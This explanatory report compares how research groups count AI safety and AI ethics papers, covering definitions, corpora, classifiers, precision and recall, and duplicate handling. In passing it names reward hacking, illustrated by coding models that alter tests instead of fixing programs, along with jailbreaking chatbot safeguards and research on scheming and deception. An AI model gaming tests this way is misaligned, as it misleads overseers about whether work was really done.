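# Counting research papers on AI safety and AI ethics: methods, results and reliability

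## What a paper count is and what the main ones report

Bibliometrics is the measurement of research through its publications, including how many papers appear on a subject, who writes them, and how often later papers cite them. Its simplest form is the paper count, in which a researcher gathers a set of papers (the corpus) and calculates what share of them are on a given subject. Several groups have counted papers on the safety and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) this way, and their published shares for recent years range from about 2% to about 12%.

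People count these papers mostly to learn whether research effort matches the risks that people worry about. No public record shows how many hours or how much money researchers spend on each risk, so the number of papers, which are public and dated, serves as a rough stand-in. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly data survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses accepted papers as one signal of how much research attention the responsible use of AI is getting. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, counts papers to get an overview of safety research that would help in judging which parts of it to prioritise.

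Other researchers count papers to find neglected topics. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences for work on how chatbots affect their users' thinking and mental health, and found 10 articles among roughly 18,000 from 2025. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whose harms get attention. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified from 2020 to 2025, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Both pairs worked from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed papers that discuss these subjects only in the main text. Still, this limitation alone probably doesn't explain such large gaps.

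### The two research traditions

AI safety research asks how to keep capable AI systems doing what people intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a machine far more intelligent than people could pose to human survival. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then restated this concern as a list of engineering problems. One is reward hacking, where a system learns to collect its reward without doing the task, as when a coding model alters the tests instead of fixing the program. At the big conferences, though, the most common safety papers are about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A typical one might trace which internal computations lead a language model to a false answer.

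AI ethics research studies the harm that AI systems do to people and groups, often harm that has already happened, and who should be held responsible for it. Its central concerns are fairness, accountability and transparency. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers attribute it to the institutions and history that shaped the system. The typical subject is bias in automated decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that it was the most frequent specific concern within the largest category of risk in 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences. A paper on such bias might test whether a hospital's software refers Black patients for extra care less often than equally ill white patients.

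AI safety and AI ethics research overlap. An ethics researcher who wants a bank to explain why it refused a loan and a safety researcher who wants to understand a model's internal workings both face opaque systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Roytburg and Miller searched 6,442 papers for each field's vocabulary and found terms from both in 609 of them.

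Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a continuing struggle between the two fields over scarce resources, including public attention and funding. One criticism, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes draws talent and money away from addressing harms that already fall on marginalised communities. Critics on the other side complain that calls for justice or inclusivity seldom identify specific changes engineers could make to a model. Paper counts bear on this dispute because they measure each side's output, but they cannot settle it, since a rising share for one field does not show that its growth held the other back.

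### Shares, precision and recall

Most teams do not have time to read tens of thousands of abstracts, so large counts rely on software to sort the papers. The software flags some papers that do not belong and misses some that do. The flagged share can therefore differ from the true share, which is the share that careful human readers would find using the same definition.

Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers, 50 of which are about AI safety. A program flags 60 papers as being about safety, but only 40 of them are, so it has wrongly included 20 papers and missed 10.

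- The true share is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.
- The flagged share is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.
- Precision is the fraction of flagged papers that truly belong: 40 out of 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the fraction of the papers that truly belong which the program flags: 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the fraction of papers that do not belong which the program flags anyway: 20 out of 950, or about 2%.

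The false positive rate is the easiest of these to misread. Even when the rate is only 2%, papers on other subjects make up a third of everything the program flags in this example, because they outnumber safety papers 19 to one. Safety papers are rare at most conferences, so anyone who counts them faces the same imbalance.

The total can also be more accurate than the sorting behind it. The program misclassified 30 papers but missed the true share by only one percentage point, because the 20 papers it wrongly added and the 10 it overlooked partly cancel out. That may be good enough for someone who wants only the total, but the list is a poor basis for studying which topics the flagged papers cover or who wrote them, because one-third of those papers don't belong on it.

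None of these measures shows whether the definition was sensible. Two careful readers who define AI safety differently would each correctly count a different share of the same 1,000 papers as AI safety, and a program could match either reader perfectly.

### The main estimates

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, runs the widest search. It covers the English-language articles about AI in a merged database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, according to its *Documentation*. In *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025), ETO estimated that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023.

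The other main estimates cover conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their most prominent peer-reviewed work. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading conferences in machine learning, and AAAI covers AI more generally. FAccT and AIES specialise in ethics and the effects of AI on society.

These groups did not all count the same thing. In the table below, "broad safety" includes robustness (whether a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, bias and alignment with human intentions. "Frontier safety" covers only misalignment, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI systems. "Responsible AI" is the Stanford report's umbrella term for privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. A trained classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort papers into categories, while a language model can follow a written definition directly.

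| Estimate | Corpus | Years | What it counts | Sorting method | Headline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles of all kinds | 2018–2023 | Broad safety | Trained classifier | About 2% |
| Stanford HAI | Papers at AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AIES and FAccT | 2019–2025 | Responsible AI | Keywords | About 8% at each of the four general conferences in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | Frontier safety | Language model | 4.2% over the whole period; 8.3% in 2026 |
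| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers at 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | Safety and ethics together | Keywords, then a language model | 6.3% |

Some of these figures call for caution. The 6.3% is simply the 6,442 papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, divided by the 102,329 they started from. They were studying who writes papers with whom, and they found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. Papers with only safety vocabulary make up 2.8% of their corpus and papers with only ethics vocabulary 2.9%. Papers with both account for the rest of the 6.3%.

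The 8.3% figure covers only part of 2026, since it excludes that year's NeurIPS. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports 6.1% for 2025, the last complete year.

The two figures near 8% cover different sets of topics, so they don't confirm each other. Stanford HAI counted privacy and fairness papers along with safety papers, and reported that their share at the general conferences has been flat since 2019. The LessWrong count covered only frontier safety and found that its share had risen roughly 25-fold from 0.3% in 2019. The Stanford report also gives much higher shares for the specialist conferences, which are dedicated to this kind of work: 55% at AIES and 67% at FAccT.

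The 2% is the oldest of the headline figures. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) reports that ETO's data now run from 2019 to 2024, and the new country tables allow a rough update of that figure. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. For AI as a whole, ETO lists 459,932 articles with an author at a Chinese organisation, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million. Dividing the first total by the second gives a safety share of about 3%. This estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded, but it suggests that 2% is now somewhat low as a description of ETO's own data.

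In a 2026 count, Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. By their count, frontier safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it passed ethics, at 6.0%. Chalkidis and Søgaard, also in 2026, used keywords and found that AI safety rose from about 9% of papers at leading conferences in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. The two safety figures for 2025 differ by about a factor of two, even though the conferences largely overlap.

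A sound count of this kind takes five steps:

1. Define the field. The definition has to settle awkward cases, such as whether a paper on image recognition in fog counts as safety research.
2. Choose the papers. This means picking both the corpus to search and the total to divide by.
3. Sort them, with a keyword list, a trained classifier or a language model.
4. Correct for errors. People read a sample of the papers, estimate the precision and recall of the sorting, and adjust the flagged share to match.
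5. Interpret the result, which means working out how much a share of papers can reveal about the research effort behind it.

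## Deciding what counts as safety or ethics research

A paper on image recognition in fog counts as AI safety research under ETO's definition, because fog is a real-world condition in which a system trained on clear pictures may fail. Under the scheme in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the same paper would most likely fall under reliability, outside the safety total. Both classifications are defensible, since teams that count AI safety papers have to draw the boundary themselves. ETO points out that the field has no authoritative journal and that the leading research repositories have no single category for it.

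### Four working definitions

| Count | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Research on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real use with minimal adverse side effects, including robustness, explainability, bias and alignment | Theory of ethics or fairness, most privacy work, most public policy, research agendas, studies of the field itself |
| Stanford HAI | Four responsible AI subtopics: privacy and data governance; fairness and bias; transparency and explainability; security and safety | Everything else, including other parts of responsible AI such as environmental effects |
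| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Frontier safety and misalignment | Three separate classes: truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; general capabilities |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety: technical work to make advanced AI systems robust, reliable and true to their makers' intentions. Ethics: the societal, moral and philosophical implications of AI | Applications of AI to other fields, datasets and surveys that add nothing new on safety or ethics, ordinary software engineering, loosely related papers |

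ETO's definition starts from the problem that an AI system may do well on its developers' test data and then meet different data, stricter demands or malicious inputs in use. Only work that bears directly on this problem counts. ETO would probably exclude an article arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory and that AI developers should therefore favour it, but include one describing a method for making a system follow utilitarian values. It also excludes a new training technique that makes models more accurate in general, although accuracy helps with robustness.

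Developers often don't say what a system is meant to do, so ETO's annotators infer it. They assume that developers don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, they assume that carmakers don't intend their self-driving cars to kill people, and that the designers of credit-scoring software don't intend it to discriminate illegally. A biased credit score is therefore a failure to perform the intended function, so research on bias counts as safety research.

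Some of ETO's exclusions are surprising, given that it calls its definition "broad by design". Its rule against research agendas seems to exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 list of engineering problems. It also excludes work on indirect effects, such as an article on how widespread AI might destabilise governments.

Stanford HAI divides responsible AI into 14 dimensions, but its paper count covers only four subtopics, which it says are not exhaustive. A keyword list in its appendix defines each subtopic, and people or a language model then check the matches. The lists include "adversarial attack", "differential privacy" and "safety", but not "alignment", "reward hacking" or "robustness", even though robustness is one of the 14 dimensions.

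The LessWrong count puts each paper in exactly one of four classes. Silva and Oduro use almost the same classes and give a written definition of each. They define safety research as work to understand, align or secure highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They define ethics research as work on harms to people and groups, usually from systems that are already in use or could be today. They chose the narrow definition of safety because that definition determines which risks trigger action under AI companies' safety frameworks. They gave reliability its own class to keep ordinary engineering improvements out of the safety total.

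Roytburg and Miller wrote their definitions as instructions for a language model, with one example to include and one to exclude for each field. Safety research includes methods that make language models less likely to produce harmful content, but not work on protecting a system from ordinary cyberattacks. Ethics research includes studies of how hiring algorithms perpetuate gender bias, but not papers that use AI to solve an ethical problem in another field. ETO similarly does not count AI for preventing crime as AI safety.

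### Six abstracts under each definition

The table below applies the definitions to six invented abstracts. The four-class column follows Silva and Oduro's rules for borderline cases.

| Invented abstract | ETO | Stanford HAI | Four-class scheme | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness metric: a test of whether a loan model makes mistakes equally often for men and women | Yes | Yes | Ethics | Ethics |
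| Adversarial image attack: tiny changes to pixels that make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign | Yes | Yes | Reliability | Safety |
| Feature attribution: a method for highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that led a model to its diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Reliability | Safety |
| Reward hacking: a study of coding models that alter the tests instead of fixing the program | Yes | No | Safety | Safety |
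| Privacy-preserving training: a way to train a model on hospital records without its memorising any one patient's details | No | Yes | Ethics | Ethics |
| Regulation essay: an argument that companies should need a licence to sell AI that screens job applicants | No | No | Ethics | Ethics |
| **Number admitted** | **4** | **4** | **1 as safety, 3 as ethics** | **3 as safety, 3 as ethics** |

ETO and Stanford HAI each include four of the six abstracts. They share three, and the fourth is the reward-hacking study for ETO and the privacy method for Stanford HAI. Only Roytburg and Miller's pair of definitions covers all six. The reward-hacking study is the only abstract that counts as safety in the four-class scheme, and the only one on a technical safety problem that Stanford HAI's keywords would miss.

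A few of these answers are less certain than the table suggests. The reward-hacking abstract would match Stanford HAI's keywords if it contained the word "safety", and the regulation essay would match if it proposed "audits". ETO says only that public policy research is "less likely" to qualify, and it lists some interventions related to AI governance among its inclusions. It is unclear whether the LessWrong count would include the image attack. The count lists adversarial robustness as a safety topic, and that topic was its largest in 2020–2022, before chatbots were in wide use, so its safety total probably includes some attacks on image classifiers.

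Real papers show a similar pattern. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that both they and Roytburg and Miller had classified. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled ethics, Silva and Oduro gave 81% the same label. They did so for only 27% of the papers labelled safety, and put 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Silva and Oduro attribute the gap to Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety, which includes robustness and all explainability. That explains the reliability papers well, but not the general machine learning papers as well. Silva and Oduro say those papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. If they are right, many of those papers are sorting errors rather than a disagreement over what safety means.

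### Four hard boundaries

The classification of interpretability affects the totals most, because it is the largest safety topic in both four-class counts, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers on LessWrong and 761 of 2,182 for Silva and Oduro. ETO includes all explainability research. Silva and Oduro divide the work by purpose. They count research that gives general insight into how models reason as safety, even if it uses toy models. They count explanations for the people whom a decision affects as ethics, and after-the-fact explanations of narrow systems as reliability. The chest X-ray method above could therefore change class if its authors rewrote the abstract around a patient's right to an explanation. Roytburg and Miller had categorised 344 of the shared papers as explainability. Under Silva and Oduro's scheme, 45% of these went to reliability, 19% to safety, 18% to ethics and 18% to general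 machine learning.

Adversarial robustness covers both altering pixels to fool an image classifier and wording a request to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Silva and Oduro count attacks on narrow vision models as reliability and attacks on language models as safety. This rule is easy to apply because an annotator only has to identify the system under attack, but it can create an artificial trend. A researcher who moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models in 2023 would start to appear in the safety count while still working on the same kind of problem.

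There is no agreed way to classify hallucination, in which a language model presents a falsehood as fact. Both four-class schemes put truthfulness with reliability, whereas Roytburg and Miller list "truthfulness" and "honesty" among their safety keywords, next to deception. Stanford HAI includes factuality in its 14 dimensions but not in the four subtopics it counts. ETO does not name hallucination. Its core definition would cover a method that stops a medical chatbot from inventing drug doses, but probably not a paper reporting a higher score on a quiz, because ETO is wary of papers that rely on benchmark gains. One workable rule is to treat a wrong answer as an accuracy problem if the model never learned the right one, and as a safety problem if the model misleads its user about something it has learned. Readers can't tell which problem a paper addresses if its abstract mentions only "false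 outputs".

Research on training with human preferences is hard to classify because the training has two purposes. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or to write a better cover letter. The LessWrong count has 457 papers under alignment training, its second-largest safety topic. ETO includes alignment with human values and intentions but excludes general improvements in performance, so it can count some papers on this technique and exclude others.

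Silva and Oduro scored how central the safety concern was to each paper. A score of one meant that safety was a side note, two that it was a goal equal to the others, and three that it was the main goal. They dropped every paper that scored one, which removed 31% of the safety papers from their first screening. The approach is sensible, but motive is hard to judge from an abstract, and they describe this score as the weakest of their labels. The LessWrong count also scores how centrally each paper addresses safety, on a seven-point scale.

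### Counting three areas instead of the whole field

Another way to handle an unclear boundary is to count only parts of the field. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also runs ETO, Toner and Acharya (2022) called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and studied only three kinds of technical research: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people, for instance by watching what they do, rather than having a programmer specify it. Toner and Acharya took these areas from overviews by the AI company DeepMind and the funder Open Philanthropy, and said that the three did not cover all of AI safety.

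CSET's map of science groups papers into clusters based on citations between them. Toner and Acharya chose a set of keywords, leaving out terms that other researchers also use widely, such as "distributional shift". They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. They read titles to narrow these to 13, then read a sample of titles and abstracts from each and dropped every cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. The eight remaining clusters held 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the more than 1.9 million in all the clusters that were mostly about AI.

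Even this limited scope required judgement. Robustness was the clearest area, and its largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples like the altered stop sign. Interpretability was harder to judge. Toner and Acharya excluded a cluster on "disentanglement", which trains models to represent the world in cleanly separated concepts, because researchers often pursue it for reasons other than interpretability. Reward learning fitted the scope worst, because much of the work in its clusters seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Toner and Acharya included research on robots that imitate people, but called the decision borderline because much of that research did not seem aimed at more nuanced descriptions of a robot's goal. The difficulty shows in their estimates for one reward-learning cluster, where they give the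 share of relevant papers as 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix.

Toner and Acharya did not count a cluster of 1,268 papers and books on AI risk and the future of AI, which included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, because it was not mainly technical research on any of their three areas. They described it in an appendix instead, even though they judged 41% of it relevant to AI safety, just above their cut-off. Their total is useful for tracking technical work in the three areas. It is probably too low as an estimate of all AI safety research, although the unrelated papers in the eight clusters raise it.

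### Broad or narrow

The main argument for a broad definition is that nobody has the authority to impose a narrow one. ETO wanted to serve users with different ideas of AI safety, and a broad count is less likely to leave out research that some of them care about. A broad definition is also closer to how policy-makers use the term. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues write for governments, covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definition is narrower. The official guidelines behind Stanford HAI's framework, including those of the European Union and the OECD, cover fairness and privacy as well as safety.

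Even when a broad total includes the topic a user cares about, it doesn't show how much of the research is on that topic. ETO warns that its figures may describe a different body of research from the one that people with longer-term concerns have in mind. If the number of papers explaining X-ray diagnoses doubled while work on loss of control did not grow, a broad count would show safety research growing, which would mislead anyone worried about catastrophe.

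Some people define safety research much more narrowly than the four-class counts do. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* collects work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its compilers called some of Dan Hendrycks's papers "very borderline". The compiler did not doubt their quality, but thought the work would have happened even if nobody's research were motivated by the safety of transformative AI. A count on this basis would measure the extra work prompted by concern about such AI, which a funder might want to know. But annotators would have to judge whether each paper would have been written without that concern, and two careful people could easily disagree.

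A narrow definition also does not guarantee that a count measures work on catastrophic risk. In Silva and Oduro's count, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. In the LessWrong count, 101 of the 2,328 safety papers (about 4%) were on the same four topics. These numbers understate the relevant work, since research on interpretability or on overseeing advanced systems may also reduce catastrophic risk, but no one has managed to score how much. The LessWrong post does not rate papers for relevance to existential risk, because its authors found that language models judged this poorly and that human judgements could be contradictory.

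Silva and Oduro raise a different objection to the narrow definition, even though they use it. They argue that calling some harms catastrophes and others bias reflects who suffers them rather than how severe they are. Someone who accepts this could still use narrow classes if they report ethics beside safety and do not treat the safety total as a measure of all work on preventing harm.

Small, separate classes seem better for most purposes, because readers can add them together but can't split a broad total. Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition of safety add the reliability class to it. This works only if the published data include every class, and it doesn't correct for papers put in the wrong class.

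### Writing a definition that others can apply

- **Start from the question.** A count of preparations for loss of control needs a frontier class. A count of research relevant to an anti-discrimination law needs fairness papers, whatever the label on them.
- **Say how central the subject must be.** ETO requires it to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article is not enough.
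- **Settle the hard cases by name.** The definition should say where interpretability, adversarial robustness, hallucination and preference training go, preferably with an example on each side of the line, as Roytburg and Miller provide.
- **Give a rule for doubtful papers.** ETO leaves a paper out if its argument or its relevance is unclear. Silva and Oduro keep doubtful papers at the first screening, because a second reading can remove a paper but cannot recover one that the first reading discarded. Either rule can work, but annotators who follow different ones will produce different totals.
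- **State whether classes can overlap.** Stanford HAI allows a paper to have several subtopics, so its four subtopic counts for 2025 add up to 1,756 although there were only 1,521 papers.
- **Try the definition on real papers.** ETO had CSET staff label articles with its draft and revised the wording over several rounds. People who did not write the definition are the best testers, since they can't fill its gaps from memory.
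- **Check that a language model follows the definition.** Researchers at Caltech ask whether a model that labels a text "toxic" is using the definition it received or one it had already learned. "AI safety" carries the same risk. One test is to change a rule, for example by moving privacy from ethics to safety, and see whether the labels change with it.
- **Separate findings from consequences of the definition.** Silva and Oduro's rules send most work on social bias in language models to ethics, so they do not treat the near-absence of race from safety papers as sufficient evidence on its own. They also looked at where papers on race appeared and what vocabulary the abstracts used, neither of which depends on the class.

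## Choosing the papers to search and the total to divide by

However carefully researchers define AI safety, they can only count papers that are in their corpus. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues about building AI systems that do not resist correction, would count as safety research under almost any definition. But it appeared at a workshop of the AAAI conference, so a count of the main programme would miss it.

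The choice of corpus also affects the total to divide by. Calculating the share of AI papers that are about safety requires a count of all AI papers. Most databases cover all of science, so researchers have to decide which papers are about AI, and the total is therefore an estimate too.

### What each corpus leaves out

| Corpus | What it contains | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Merged Academic Corpus, which CSET and ETO maintain | More than 280 million articles from five sources, including OpenAlex and arXiv | Forum posts, reports that appear only on company websites, many Chinese-language journals |
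| OpenAlex | A free catalogue of papers, authors and institutions | Forum posts and most company reports; many records lack an author's country |
| Scopus | The publisher Elsevier's index, mainly of peer-reviewed work | Most preprints, forum posts, company reports |
| arXiv | Preprints, which authors post themselves before or without peer review | Papers that appear only in a journal or book, as many in law and philosophy do |
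| Conference proceedings | The papers a conference accepted for its main programme | Journal articles, most workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted |

None of these covers the web forums where safety researchers publish some of their work. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, noted that a considerable amount of interesting safety research appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work. Companies and armed forces also do research they do not publish, and ETO cannot tell how much.

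Many papers have incomplete database records. ETO, for example, has no abstract for 51% of the articles in its merged corpus. Its AI models can run on an English title alone, but a title like "Who guards the guards?" reveals little about the paper's subject. The share of missing abstracts is probably lower for AI papers, because the corpus covers every subject and includes articles from long before the recent growth in AI research.

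Missing Chinese-language papers are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a world total. Many Chinese articles appear only in China-based journals that ETO doesn't cover. Earlier versions of its corpus covered these journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access.

ETO's country tables imply that about 1.5% of English-language AI articles with an author at a Chinese organisation are about safety, compared with 4.5% for American organisations. If the corpus lacks 500,000 Chinese-language AI articles from 2019–2024, and 1.5% of those are also about safety, then by a rough calculation adding them would lower the worldwide safety share from about 3.1% to 2.7%. That change is noticeable, but much smaller than the differences between the main published estimates.

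Conference proceedings are far smaller and easier to work with. Almost every paper has an English title and abstract, the total is the number of accepted papers, and papers at a machine learning conference don't have to be sorted into AI and non-AI. But proceedings cover only a small part of AI research. The three conferences in the LessWrong count accepted roughly 7,000 papers a year between them, about 3% of the AI publications that Stanford HAI found for 2024. They are a good source for what leading researchers work on, but a poor one for AI research in hospitals or engineering firms.

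### Deciding which papers are about AI

When CSET opened in 2019, it needed a way to find AI research. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, explain why the usual methods were inadequate. Standard subject classifications follow traditional disciplines, but AI research spans several of them. Keyword lists take a lot of work to build and go out of date as vocabulary changes. Grouping papers by their citations can find relevant work that uses different words, but the groups don't match topics neatly.

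CSET identifies AI papers using models trained on arXiv's subject tags, which authors choose when they post a preprint and arXiv's editors correct where necessary. It used the titles and abstracts of these preprints to train separate models for AI, computer vision, language processing and robotics. It then ran the models on every other article in its corpus from 2010 onwards that had an English title or abstract. An article counts as AI if any of the four models flags it, so a paper on warehouse robots can count even if only the robotics model flags it.

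These models misclassify some papers. Aiken and colleagues report a precision of 80% and a recall of 75% for a cybersecurity model that CSET built in the same way. If the AI models were about as accurate, the papers they wrongly flagged would mostly offset the ones they missed, and the flagged total would be about 6% too low. This error is small compared with the disagreements over what counts as AI research.

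Stanford HAI takes its papers from OpenAlex and sorts them with the CSO Classifier, a program that uses the Computer Science Ontology, a map of about 15,000 research topics and the links between them. The classifier first searches a paper's title and abstract for exact topic names. Next, it uses similarities in meaning between words to infer topics that the authors didn't name. It then removes topics that seem out of place and adds the broader areas that the remaining topics belong to. A paper whose abstract mentions only a particular kind of neural network can therefore still count as an AI paper.

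The two methods give different totals. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up 6.3% on the year before. The earlier estimate from ETO's tables was about 1.84 million for 2019–2024, or 307,000 a year. ETO's figures for medical AI suggest a similar total, since nearly 200,000 articles make up roughly 10% of its AI research. Stanford HAI's count has been rising, so its average for the same six years is probably well below 258,000, which would make the gap between the two sources wider than these figures show. The gap may be partly due to scope, since Stanford HAI describes its total as AI publications in computer science, whereas CSET designed its models to find AI research in any discipline.

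Other definitions produce much larger numbers. According to Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), a white paper on AI in science credited China with 273,900 AI publications in 2024, or 29% of the world total, which implies about 944,000 worldwide. Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence* used a definition broad enough to include whole fields such as bioinformatics and computational chemistry, where many papers involve a lot of computing but no AI.

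The table below divides the same number of safety papers, roughly 9,400 a year, by each total. This is one-sixth of the 56,000 estimated earlier from ETO's six years of data.

| Source of the total | Period | AI papers a year | Share if 9,400 are about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | 258,000 | 3.6% |
| ETO | 2019–2024 average | 307,000 | 3.1% |
| White paper reported by Yicai | 2024 | 944,000 | 1.0% |

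Only the middle row is a true share, because its safety papers and its total come from the same corpus. The other rows show how much the choice of total matters, since a larger total could cut the safety share by two-thirds without any safety papers being reclassified.

One organisation's total can also change this much between editions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* used CSET data and put the number of AI publications in 2021 at almost 500,000. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gave about 242,000 for 2022, an increase of 1.1%, which implies about 240,000 for 2021. The total fell because CSET had changed its sources and methods, not because AI research had halved. Growth was similar in both series, at about 2.5-fold between 2010 and 2021 in the older one and about 2.7-fold in the newer one. A revised method can therefore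 make totals from different editions incomparable while leaving the trend roughly the same, provided that nobody joins the old series to the new one.

Even with a fixed corpus, it is easy to divide by the wrong total. Stanford HAI reports that machine learning made up 37% of AI research in 2024. Its classifier can assign several topics to one paper, and 37% appears to be machine learning's share of all topic labels. Its share of papers would be about 76% (196,000 out of 258,000).

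### Duplicates, late records and missing countries

Many machine learning papers appear first as preprints and months later in conference proceedings. Some are later published as journal articles too. A database that draws on several sources may contain all three versions of the same paper.

ETO looks for duplicates by comparing titles, abstracts, reference lists and DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to papers. It treats two records as the same article if they match on any two of these, or on one of them plus either the year or the authors' surnames. It also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are almost identical. If authors rewrite their abstract for a conference but keep the title, ETO will still match the records by title and surnames. If they also change the title and add a few references, ETO may count the paper twice.

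Duplicates distort a share only when they are more common for one kind of paper than for another. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 papers are about safety. If every paper appears twice, the share is still 5%. If every safety paper appears twice but only 40% of the others do, the database contains 100 safety records out of 1,430, and the share rises to 7%.

After merging a paper's versions, researchers must choose which year to count it in. ETO uses the earliest year. A paper that went online in October 2023 and appeared at a conference in July 2024 therefore counts toward 2023 in ETO's data and toward 2024 in a conference count. Two accurate counts could easily date the same rise in safety research a year apart.

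New papers also take time to reach the databases. ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, and its *Country AI Activity Metrics* dataset marks the years to treat with caution. A dip at the end of a chart is often due only to missing records. The delay affects shares less than raw counts because it reduces both the number of safety papers and the total. Shares can still mislead if preprints reach the databases sooner than journal articles and safety researchers post more preprints than other researchers do. A paper's publication venue may also be updated late. Stanford HAI notes that some recent conference papers may still be listed as preprints, so a search filtered by conference will miss them.

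Country figures are also less reliable because many records don't say where the authors work. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of AI publications from 2024, a jump that it thinks reflects changes in the database's records. America's share fell by about three percentage points that year, to 7.3%, and some of that fall may be due to the missing data. Counting only publications with a known country raises America's share to about 12% and China's from 17.8% to 29%. These higher shares are accurate for all publications only if country data is missing equally often for every country, which may not be true.

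Both Stanford HAI and ETO count a paper once for every country where an author works. This is a reasonable way to measure how many papers a country took part in, but the national figures add up to more than the number of papers. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) gets its world total by adding up CSET's country figures. That total counts a paper with authors in America, Britain and China three times and leaves out papers with no known country. It's hard to tell whether the total is too high or too low, so it's a poor number to divide by. Fractional counting avoids the double counting by giving each of the three countries a third of the paper.

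### Two counts based on Scopus

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. It found 608 publications from 1995 to 20 June 2025, including 198 from 2024. ETO's average of about 9,400 a year is nearly 50 times the 2024 count. ETO's broad definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

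The papers they found are also an odd sample of the field. Only 17 came from NeurIPS. The University of Louisville and Oxford tied as the most productive institutions, with 25 publications each, while MIT had eight and Google seven. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, had 25 publications in the set, which probably explains his university's position. One of the 20 most cited papers was a review of batteries for aircraft propulsion. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the field's best-known papers, was not among them, even though its title contains the search phrase. This is probably because it came out as a preprint.

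The choice of Scopus explains only some of the missing papers. Scopus indexes NeurIPS, but a NeurIPS paper on reward hacking may never use the words "AI safety". Searching a better database for the same two phrases would recover the preprints but not most of those NeurIPS papers. Azmi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one database and a narrow search, and they suggest adding Web of Science and Google Scholar, but more varied search terms would probably help more.

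The number of publications Azmi and colleagues found rose from 19 in 2018 to 86 in 2023. That increase of about 350% is surprisingly close to the 312% ETO reports for the same years, so a plausible growth rate is weak evidence that a sample represents its field. Azmi and colleagues give no total for AI papers in Scopus, and their figures therefore can't show whether safety's share of AI research rose.

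Their country figures are an example of double counting. They add the national percentages for America, Britain and Germany and say that the three together account for more than 65% of the research. But the 20 countries in their table add up to 716 publications, when the total is only 608, so many papers must count for more than one country. The true combined share for the three is probably lower.

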